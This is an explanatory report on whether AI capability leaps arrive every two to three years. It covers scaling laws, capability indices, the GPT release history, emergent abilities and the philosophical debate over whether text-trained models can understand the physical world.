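# Whether AI capability leaps will keep coming every two to three years, and what limits text-based models face

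## What counts as a capability leap, and what it means for a model to be text-based

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They run products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In 2019 the best models could stay on topic for only a couple of paragraphs, but by late 2026 they write working software, operate computers and prove new theorems. Many observers describe this progress as a series of leaps, one every two to three years, marked by OpenAI's numbered GPT models. If the pattern holds, the next leap is due around 2028 or 2029. However, the models learned mostly from text, and researchers have long disagreed about how well that prepares them to work with images, machines and physical objects.

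A capability leap is a gain that is well above the preceding trend or that lets models do a kind of task their predecessors could not. Applying either criterion requires knowing roughly how models learn and how researchers score them.

### How the models learn

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a whole word or part of one. A separate program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and different companies use different tokenizers. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations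 (FLOP) used in training. It has grown more than fourfold a year in the deep learning era, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a survey of the evidence by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Companies pay for this growth because error falls fairly predictably as compute rises, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws.

The usual measure of that error is log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss. Researchers run the model on text it has not seen, record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Suppose the text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the log-perplexity is their average, 1.39. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model did about as well as a random guess among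 four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

Post-training is everything developers do to a pretrained model to make it useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes it more likely to repeat what scored well. The score can come from people who rate answers for helpfulness, or from an automatic check, such as comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution. Automatic checks made it possible to develop reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

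Log-perplexity captures almost none of this later work. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes it as a shared yardstick for the industry, but concedes that written-out reasoning raises a model's abilities drastically while leaving its log-perplexity unchanged. Some of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. As models approach it, a small fall in log-perplexity may correspond to a large gain in ability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that changing the tokenizer or dataset also changes the score, which makes comparison between companies hard.

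### Three versions of the two-to-three-year claim

The simplest version counts numbered generations, and anyone can check it against the calendar.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous one | In years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 11 June 2018 | – | – |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 248 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 469 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 1,020 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 2.4 |
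| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 392 | 1.1 |

Only the waits for GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall between two and three years. The average of all five waits is 601 days, or about twenty months, but they vary so widely that the average is of very little use for prediction. GPT-5 also broke a pattern that one could still see in early 2025, in which each wait was roughly twice the one before. It arrived about three years before autumn 2028, when that pattern would have placed it.

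Version numbers are also a poor guide to capability leaps, because companies choose their own. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a combination of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them. On OpenAI's own measure of pretraining, GPT-4 and the much later GPT-5.2 hardly differ. Companies' descriptions of their releases are no better a guide. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But he had already called GPT-5.5, a release between numbered generations, a "new class of intelligence", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*.

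One can instead count new sources of gains. 80,000 Hours writes that new drivers of progress have come along "every couple of years", and this is probably the most defensible form of the claim. Larger pretraining runs drove the GPT series' gains from 2018 to 2023. Training for reasoning reached the public in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, 548 days after GPT-4. In 2026 AI began to contribute to its own development, and Pachocki reports that it contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. These sources are about six years apart and then two. If one also counts the training on human ratings that turned a raw text predictor into ChatGPT in late 2022, the spacing looks much closer to a steady two years. The regularity depends a good deal on which sources one includes, and three or four entries are little to extrapolate from.

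A leap can also occur when a smoothly improving model crosses a threshold. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that two models of late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, were each only incrementally better than their predecessors, yet could suddenly solve a whole set of much harder coding problems. If a job has twenty steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job about 12% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Modest progress on single steps can therefore take a tool from useless to useful for the whole job within a release or two.

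If leaps are of this kind, their timing depends on where the useful thresholds lie, and there is no obvious reason for models to reach those thresholds at regular intervals. The leaps are also hard to forecast. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of log-perplexity.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon work

Judging whether a gain is above the trend requires a scale that covers many years. Single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) don't last long enough, because models soon score close to 100% on them. Two measures are designed to avoid this problem.

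The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which says how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. The formula for a model's expected score is

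expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and a model at 150 should score 59% on it. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and the same model should score 72%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best account for all the scores on record. Epoch AI then stretches the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The individual numbers mean nothing in themselves, but Epoch AI holds that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

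A model's time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit evaluator METR, is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR times people on tasks, mostly in software, that take from seconds to many hours, and runs each model about eight times on every task. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

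The result measures how much human labour a model can replace with a 50% chance of success, though people often mistake it for the time a model can work unattended. The model is usually much quicker than the person (METR, 2026). The figures are least certain for the strongest models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. The upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.3 times the estimate. Later that year, METR corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction alone cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

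### Lewis's objection to any claim about size

Error bars are a manageable problem, but in *General capability* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis raised the more basic problem that none of these scales has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, and we need a scale with that property to say that one gain was twice another or that progress is speeding up. Test scores rank models reasonably well but don't measure how far apart they are.

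Lewis argues that the ECI's units come from an assumption. Under the S-shaped formula above, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as three. The index applies the same shape to every benchmark, but other shapes fit about equally well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, compared the S-curve with a clipped straight line, and by Lewis's account the two explained almost the same share of the variation (0.864 against 0.868).

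The time horizon has a natural unit, minutes, but treating minutes as a measure of ability leads to odd conclusions. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719, so that one update would have added more ability than all earlier AI progress combined. Lewis finds that each doubling of the horizon matches about six percentage points more of METR's tasks completed, which makes the same update worth roughly eight points. Lewis suggests this is because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If so, steady improvement in models would be enough to produce an exponential curve, because of how human completion times grow.

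In the GPT series, the relative size of each leap depends heavily on how it is measured. The Rosetta Stone paper found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though it notes that its data on the early models were sparse. Lewis calculates that the later step was about thirty times as large as the earlier one when measured by time horizon, but many users felt it was smaller.

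Both measures show progress speeding up around 2024. A smooth change of units can turn a straight line into an exponential, but it cannot put a sharp bend into a line that had none, so Lewis suspects that the bend comes from the measures themselves. Benchmarks released from 2024 on concentrate on mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, and they separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones. At a similar point, METR's suite moves from very short tasks to long ones, where small gains in reliability compound, as in the twenty-step job. Lewis admits that the evidence is far from conclusive, and the same data would also fit a real acceleration. Still, the suspicion seems strong enough that the two measures should not be counted as independent evidence of one.

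Whether a leap counts as a gain "well above the trend" depends on the scale, and another reasonable scale may show a smaller gain or none. Claims that a model can do something no earlier model could do are easier to defend, since they require only an ordering and a clear description of the task. Lewis similarly advises arguing about specific matters, such as security incidents or economic effects, in whatever units apply to them.

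### Four senses of "text-based"

The term "text-based" is also ambiguous. In the strictest sense, a text-based model is text-only, meaning that it trains on, takes in and produces only text, as GPT-3 did. Most of the classic arguments about what a language model can never learn were about models like this.

In a looser sense, "text-based" also covers models that accept images but answer in text. Software divides the image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, which the model processes alongside the text tokens. GPT-6 Astra is text-based in this sense, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specifies text and images as inputs and text as the only output.

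Two models with the same inputs and outputs may have been trained differently. Developers can train a model on text and add vision later, or train it on text, images, sound and video together from the start, as Google said it did with its first Gemini models. This difference could affect how well a model grasps space and motion. The term "text-based" fits the second kind of model poorly, even if it answers only in text.

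Lastly, a model may be text-based in the way it acts. GPT-6 Astra can use a computer, run code and edit files, but it does each of these by producing a string of tokens, such as a command or an instruction to click at a certain position. The harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and memory, carries out the instruction and returns the result, often as a new screenshot. The model makes pictures the same way, by calling a separate image tool.

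The leading models of December 2026 therefore accept multimodal input, but they are text-based in the sense that they do most of their reasoning and nearly all of their acting through text and code. However, newer models sometimes solve problems while writing few or no language tokens, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026).

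## 2018 to 2020: GPT-1 to GPT-3 and the expectation of regular gains from scale

OpenAI released its first three GPT models between June 2018 and May 2020. All three had much the same design and learned by predicting the next token. They differed mainly in model size, the amount of training text and training compute, so scale was the obvious explanation when new abilities appeared.

### From separate training for each task to examples in the prompt

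In 2018, building a program to answer exam questions or spot contradictions between sentences usually required thousands of hand-labelled examples. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues that introduced GPT-1, showed that a model could first learn much of what it needed from ordinary text. They pretrained GPT-1 on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it, or trained it a little further, on labelled examples for one task. Three passes through those examples were usually enough. GPT-1 beat the best existing systems on 9 of 12 datasets. On a test of choosing the right ending to a short story, it scored 86.5%, against a previous best of 77.6%. But each new task still required its own labelled data and fine-tuning.

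GPT-2 could attempt tasks without that extra round. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a model more than ten times as large as GPT-1, trained on 8 million web pages, that could translate, summarise and answer questions to some degree when prompted in the right way. It set a record of 63.2% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which people score above 95%. GPT-2 could also write a coherent page of prose, though OpenAI needed a few tries for each good sample, and the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. It was still far worse than specialised systems at most practical tasks.

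GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. The user writes out some solved cases and adds an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, typically gave it between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit. On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last score was higher than that of a fine-tuned system that could look up answers in a database. On LAMBADA, examples raised GPT-3's score from 76.2% to 86.4% but cut the accuracy of the smallest model in the series by almost 20 points, so the ability to use examples seems to have come with size.

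Brown and colleagues also invented tasks that were unlikely to occur in the training text. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word that had a random punctuation mark or space inserted between each pair of letters. It succeeded about 8% of the time when given only an instruction and about 67% of the time when also given examples. In other tests, it almost never reversed the letters of a word correctly, and it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

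Training these models took about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations. The figures for its predecessors are rougher. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, implies about 10^21 for GPT-2 and reports that each GPT release up to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, which would put GPT-1 somewhere near 10^19.

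| | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 100 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | near 10^19 | about 10^21 | 3 × 10^23 |
| How it took on a new task | fine-tuning on labelled data | a suitable prompt, with weak results | examples in the prompt |

### What 100 times more compute does to the loss

Four months before GPT-3 came out, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published the main quantitative reason to expect that such a large model would be worth training. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss (log-perplexity) of each. Provided that the compute was well divided between model size and training length, the loss followed a simple formula:

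L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Here *C* is training compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Multiplying *C* by 100 multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.05), or 0.79, whatever the starting point. At GPT-2's 10^21 operations the formula gives a loss of 2.35, and at 10^23 it gives 1.87. Perplexity falls from 10.5 to 6.5, equivalent to choosing among 6.5 equally likely tokens instead of 10.5. Another 100-fold increase brings the loss to 1.48, so the second step takes 100 times as much compute as the first and lowers the loss by slightly less.

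These returns were poor but very steady. GPT-3 extended the range of the data by two orders of magnitude, and Brown and colleagues found at most a slight departure from the trend. A company could therefore estimate a model's loss before paying to train it.

Kaplan and colleagues also advised on how to spend a larger budget, and this advice turned out to be wrong. For ten times the compute they recommended a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

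L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of text. The second is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. For GPT-3 the second term is 0.06 and the third is 0.25, so the shortage of text raised its loss about four times as much as its limited size did.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, with the same amount of compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher. They trace the earlier mistake partly to the schedule by which developers normally shrink each adjustment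 to the model as training proceeds. A model reaches its best loss only if this schedule ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, so the losses they recorded partway through were too high.

Under the newer formula, 100 times more compute means ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Starting from Chinchilla, this lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81. That is a fall of 6%, compared with 21% under the older formula, but the part of the loss above the floor halves, from 0.25 to 0.12. It isn't obvious whether the total loss or the part above the floor matters more for what a model can do, though Kaplan and colleagues suspected it was the part above the floor.

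The position of the floor is uncertain. A later refit of the data, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), roughly agreed on the terms for model size but produced significantly different parameters overall, mainly because of the floor and the exponent for text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that a scaling law is a local fit whose slope can change with the training setup. Kaplan and colleagues expected their own law to break down at or before about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days. Henshall (2023), in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, gives an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4. That is about 24 times the predicted breaking point, yet GPT-4 was still much better than its predecessor.

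### How a smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden new ability

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not show which abilities to expect. Arithmetic is the clearest early example. Brown and colleagues tested models of eight sizes, all trained on the same number of tokens. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, could add or subtract two-digit numbers about half the time and solved every other kind of arithmetic problem less than 10% of the time. The largest, the full GPT-3, scored 100% on two-digit addition and 80.2% on three-digit addition. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, since a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems.

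*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

This is compatible with a smooth loss curve because the loss is an average over all text, and very little text consists of sums. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a model's probability for the correct answer rises from 10% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.00002, which is too little to notice on a chart. Kaplan and colleagues anticipated this in 2020. They compared the loss to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing anything about the particular inventions behind it.

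Others suspect that the gains look sudden because of how the tests are scored. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed this "mirage" hypothesis, which *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews. In the arithmetic tests, an answer counts only if every digit is right, so errors compound as in the twenty-step job described earlier. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets about 3% of five-digit answers right, while one that gets each digit right 95% of the time scores 77%. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to scores that give partial credit, many of the sudden jumps became gradual improvements.

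The scoring exaggerates GPT-3's jump, but a large improvement remains if we assume that errors in the digits of a three-digit answer are independent. A score of 80.2% then requires about 93% accuracy per digit, and a score below 10% means less than 46%. Per-digit accuracy would therefore have at least doubled while the model grew about thirteenfold.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) offers a more general reply by comparing models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. It finds that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold, even under continuous scores. The paper also objects that a continuous score can improve when a model has learned nothing about the task. One example is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a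 model that always gives the first option 100% averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75, even though neither model's answers depend on the questions. A smooth curve on such a score may therefore hide a real jump. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English, show discontinuities whichever score one uses.

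A third position is that the sudden abilities are mostly one ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute them to a combination of learning from the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. The LAMBADA result fits this quite well, since the examples that helped GPT-3 worsened the smallest model's performance.

The dispute about scoring matters more for forecasting than for using the models. All-or-nothing scores are often the relevant ones for users, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong line may not run. For forecasting, if the mirage hypothesis is right, researchers could predict a leap by tracking partial credit in smaller models, but if there are real thresholds in the loss, they would have to know in advance where each one lies.

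### Why a generation would take two to three years

The scaling laws contain no dates. To turn them into a schedule, one has to add two assumptions: that a new generation needs about 100 times the training compute of the last, as the GPT series suggested, and that the compute of the largest training runs grows by a constant factor *g* each year. After *t* years the largest run is g^t times its original size. The next generation is due when g^t = 100, and taking logarithms gives

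t = ln(100) / ln(g)

If training compute grows tenfold a year, the gap is two years, and if it grows fivefold, the gap is 2.9 years. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that tenfold growth was unrealistic but that fivefold growth, though ambitious, might be feasible. Past growth was a little slower. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* finds growth of 4.1 times a year for notable models and 4 to 5 times for the leading ones. These rates give a gap of between 2.9 and 3.3 years.

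A gap of two years becomes plausible again if one also counts better algorithms, which let developers reach the same result with less compute. Henshall cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic progress had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by 2.5 each year. Combined with 4.1-fold annual growth in raw compute, that makes "effective compute" grow about tenfold a year, which gives a gap of almost exactly two years. The range of two to three years therefore roughly reflects whether one counts effective or raw compute.

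The early GPT models did not keep to this schedule. GPT-2 came eight months after GPT-1, and GPT-3 came fifteen months after that. Compute grew roughly 90-fold a year between GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI could probably move this fast because its first models were cheap compared with what it could already afford. Once that slack ran out, compute grew about 67-fold in the 2.8 years from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That is 4.5-fold a year, in the middle of Epoch AI's range for leading models. So only one interval in the GPT series up to 2023 fits the formula.

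The 100-fold step is also a convention. It produces a predictable fall in loss, and three or four times that fall came with abilities that people found impressive. But neither scaling law explains why a factor of 100 should be needed, or why it should continue to be enough.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027

The best-known forecast of this kind came in 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that AI had gone from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected another jump of that size by 2027, so he called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "strikingly plausible" by that year. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

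The growth rates appear in his abstract for a talk, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Raw compute would contribute about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year, and algorithms another half. With raw compute alone, the formula would give four years per generation. With both, growth would be tenfold a year and a generation would take two years, which leaves room for two generations between 2023 and 2027. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that carries out tasks on its own.

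The comparison with schoolchildren is the weakest part of the argument, because it treats a rough impression as a scale with equal steps. *Situational Awareness Summarized* explains that Aschenbrenner also estimated what algorithms and unhobbling were worth and converted this into effective compute. Almost any improvement in AI can be counted this way, so it is hard to say what result would have counted against the argument.

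Hardware, at least, has kept pace. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete about 70 GPT-4-sized runs in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year would have given a factor of 23 since GPT-4's release, or about 70 counting from a year earlier. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double Atlanta's capacity by the end of 2026. Capacity for a 100-fold successor to GPT-4 was therefore due between three and four years after GPT-4, only slightly later than the formula suggests.

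Companies did not put all of that capacity into single training runs. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* speculatively estimates that Claude Opus 4, a leading model of 2025, was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, about seven times as many as GPT-4. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it, according to Transformer.

Aschenbrenner's prediction about AI abilities has been more accurate than his prediction that training runs would keep getting larger. Chatbots did become agents, and the year he forecast for AGI has not yet arrived. Whether the best models of late 2026 already qualify as AGI depends on the definition. But GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ on OpenAI's measure of pretraining, so most of the progress between them must have come from the parts of his account that are hardest to measure.

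## 2020 to 2023: whether a model that has only read text can know the physical world

GPT-3 answered trivia questions better than a system that could look up the answers, yet it had never seen, heard or touched anything. Critics argued that a text-only model learns how words go together but nothing about the objects they refer to, so no amount of text or compute would teach it about the physical world. If they were right, the steady gains in language predicted by the scaling laws would not bring matching gains in, say, handling objects. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

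### The symbol grounding problem

The argument predates language models. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on what they know about the world, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, but someone with no first language would go from one meaningless string of characters to the next forever. Grounding is the connection between words and the things, perceptions or actions they refer to. Harnad concluded that at least some words must get it from outside the dictionary.

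Harnad proposed that only some words need to be grounded directly in the senses. The senses supply an image of a horse, and the mind learns which features reliably separate horses from donkeys and other animals. The word "horse" attaches to those features. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn what a zebra is from the description "a striped horse". On this account, people can learn a great deal from language, provided their senses have first grounded a basic vocabulary.

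Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He thought neural networks might connect those symbols to perception. Language models are neural networks, but the text-only ones receive no sensory input. Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that these models compute over vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of symbols, which reopens Harnad's question in a new form. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* argues that using vectors makes little difference, because the numbers in a vector are still connected only to other symbols.

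### The case that text is not enough

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned Harnad's problem into an argument against language models in particular. They use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning, in their definition, is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across or get done. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. The argument then has four steps:

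1. Communicative intents are about things outside language, such as windows, bank accounts or other people.
2. A language model trains only on form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to recover its relation to anything outside language.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it reads.

The third step is the contested one, and Bender and Koller defend it with thought experiments. In the best known, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it learns to predict how one castaway will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and takes the place of one castaway. It manages small talk. When the other castaway describes her new coconut catapult, the octopus replies with a stock compliment,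 which satisfies her because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" to anything physical, so it cannot help. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller's second example uses Java code, whose meaning is less vague than that of ordinary language. They argued that a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but never shown a program running, could not execute a program, because the code does not include information about what the computer does with it. They considered the objection that some of this code consists of unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. They accepted that a model could learn some meaning from these tests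 if its developers had equipped it to recognise them, but they counted this as partial grounding.

That concession has become important because, by the same standard, a model trained by reinforcement learning on whether its programs run correctly has had access to more than form. The strict argument applies to GPT-3, but it is weak against the coding models of 2026, at least when it comes to programs.

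Bender and Koller give a weaker answer to the objection that enough text might suffice. They argue that people constantly want to say new things, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. This assumes that a system without grounding can only memorise. GPT-3, released a few weeks before they presented their paper, already made that assumption doubtful, since memorisation could hardly explain its three-digit addition.

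The thesis is also hard to test, because one could respond to nearly any success in text by concluding that the task does not require understanding. Bender and Koller say that if models trained separately on text in two languages learned to translate as accurately as models trained on translations, this would seem to contradict the thesis. But they add that one might conclude instead that accurate translation does not require understanding.

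In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) made a more easily tested claim. They described five "World Scopes", each giving a learner a wider range of experience than the last, and asked how learners at different levels would answer whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana.

| World Scope | What the learner has | What it could say about the three objects |
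|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small, curated body of text | All are common nouns for things one can hold |
| 2 | Text from the whole internet | Oranges and baseballs both roll, but their texture, softness and relative size are unclear |
| 3 | Sight and sound as well | Some are softer than others, but how much force each can take is unclear |
| 4 | A body that can act | An orange handles like a baseball, but it has a peel and is edible like a banana |

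The fifth level adds social interaction. Reporting bias is the reason to expect gaps at the second level, since people rarely write down what they assume everyone can see. Bisk and colleagues wrote that video would fill in some of these gaps and might help a model judge whether a car will fit through a tunnel. They doubted that video would teach a model whether a paper or a ceramic plate makes the better frisbee, because a model that only watches cannot throw things and see what happens.

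Bisk and colleagues also thought that returns from more text were running out. They cited LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. Three models with 1.5 to 17 billion parameters all scored below 68%, and GPT-3 scored only about eight points higher than the largest of them, despite having ten times as many parameters. But GPT-3 gained another ten points when researchers put examples in the prompt, so much of the apparent limit of text came from how people were using the model.

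Browning and LeCun (2022) argue in *AI and the limits of language* that text-based models are limited by language itself. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. They say that every way of representing something keeps some information and drops the rest. Language is good at representing discrete objects, their properties and the relations between them, but poor at representing irregular shapes, the motion of objects, the brushwork of a painting or the movements needed to surf a wave. Pictures have the opposite weakness, since nobody can draw "either Picasso or Twombly". In their view, people learn most of what they know about the world by watching it and acting in it, and much of this knowledge is never written down. People can communicate in few words only because they already share it.

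Unlike Bender and Koller, Browning and LeCun grant that language models have some genuine understanding. They call it shallow, like that of a student who has picked up the jargon, and conclude that no amount of training on language alone would bring a system close to human intelligence. Several of their examples are now out of date. They wrote that a model could explain long division without being able to do it, and that its memory covered roughly a paragraph, but models now prove new theorems and work through large bodies of code. These were faults of the models of 2022 and turned out to have little to do with language as such. The point about shapes and movements does not depend on these examples. It is also not an objection to neural networks themselves, because Browning and LeCun think such networks are very good at learning the patterns that words leave out.

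LeCun had not changed his mind by April 2026, when he said in a lecture that language models are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence needs a new approach (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He has a commercial stake in the question because he is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026).

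### Replies from philosophy and cognitive science

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the idea that a word gets its meaning from the objects it refers to. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" refer to no object, yet both have meanings. Concrete words are a problem for this idea too. A country could issue postage stamps made of clear glass, or stamps too small to see, and people would still recognise them as stamps. Something is a stamp because one pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have it delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the meaning of a concept lies mostly in its relations to other concepts, a view known as conceptual role theory.

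If this is right, nobody can tell from a model's training data whether it has meanings. One has to examine whether its internal states relate to each other as human concepts do. Piantadosi and Hill explain why training on text might produce the right relations. People's concepts shaped the text, just as gravity shaped the movements of the moon. Physicists could work back from those movements to a theory of gravity. Mathematicians have proved that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of a single one. Text could be such a record, although the theorem does not show that it is.

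Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and they accept that text alone doesn't give the octopus other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. They compare the octopus to a person who knows a good deal about water but not that it is H₂O. On their view, more senses would enrich meanings that the model already has, whereas Bender and Koller thought it had none.

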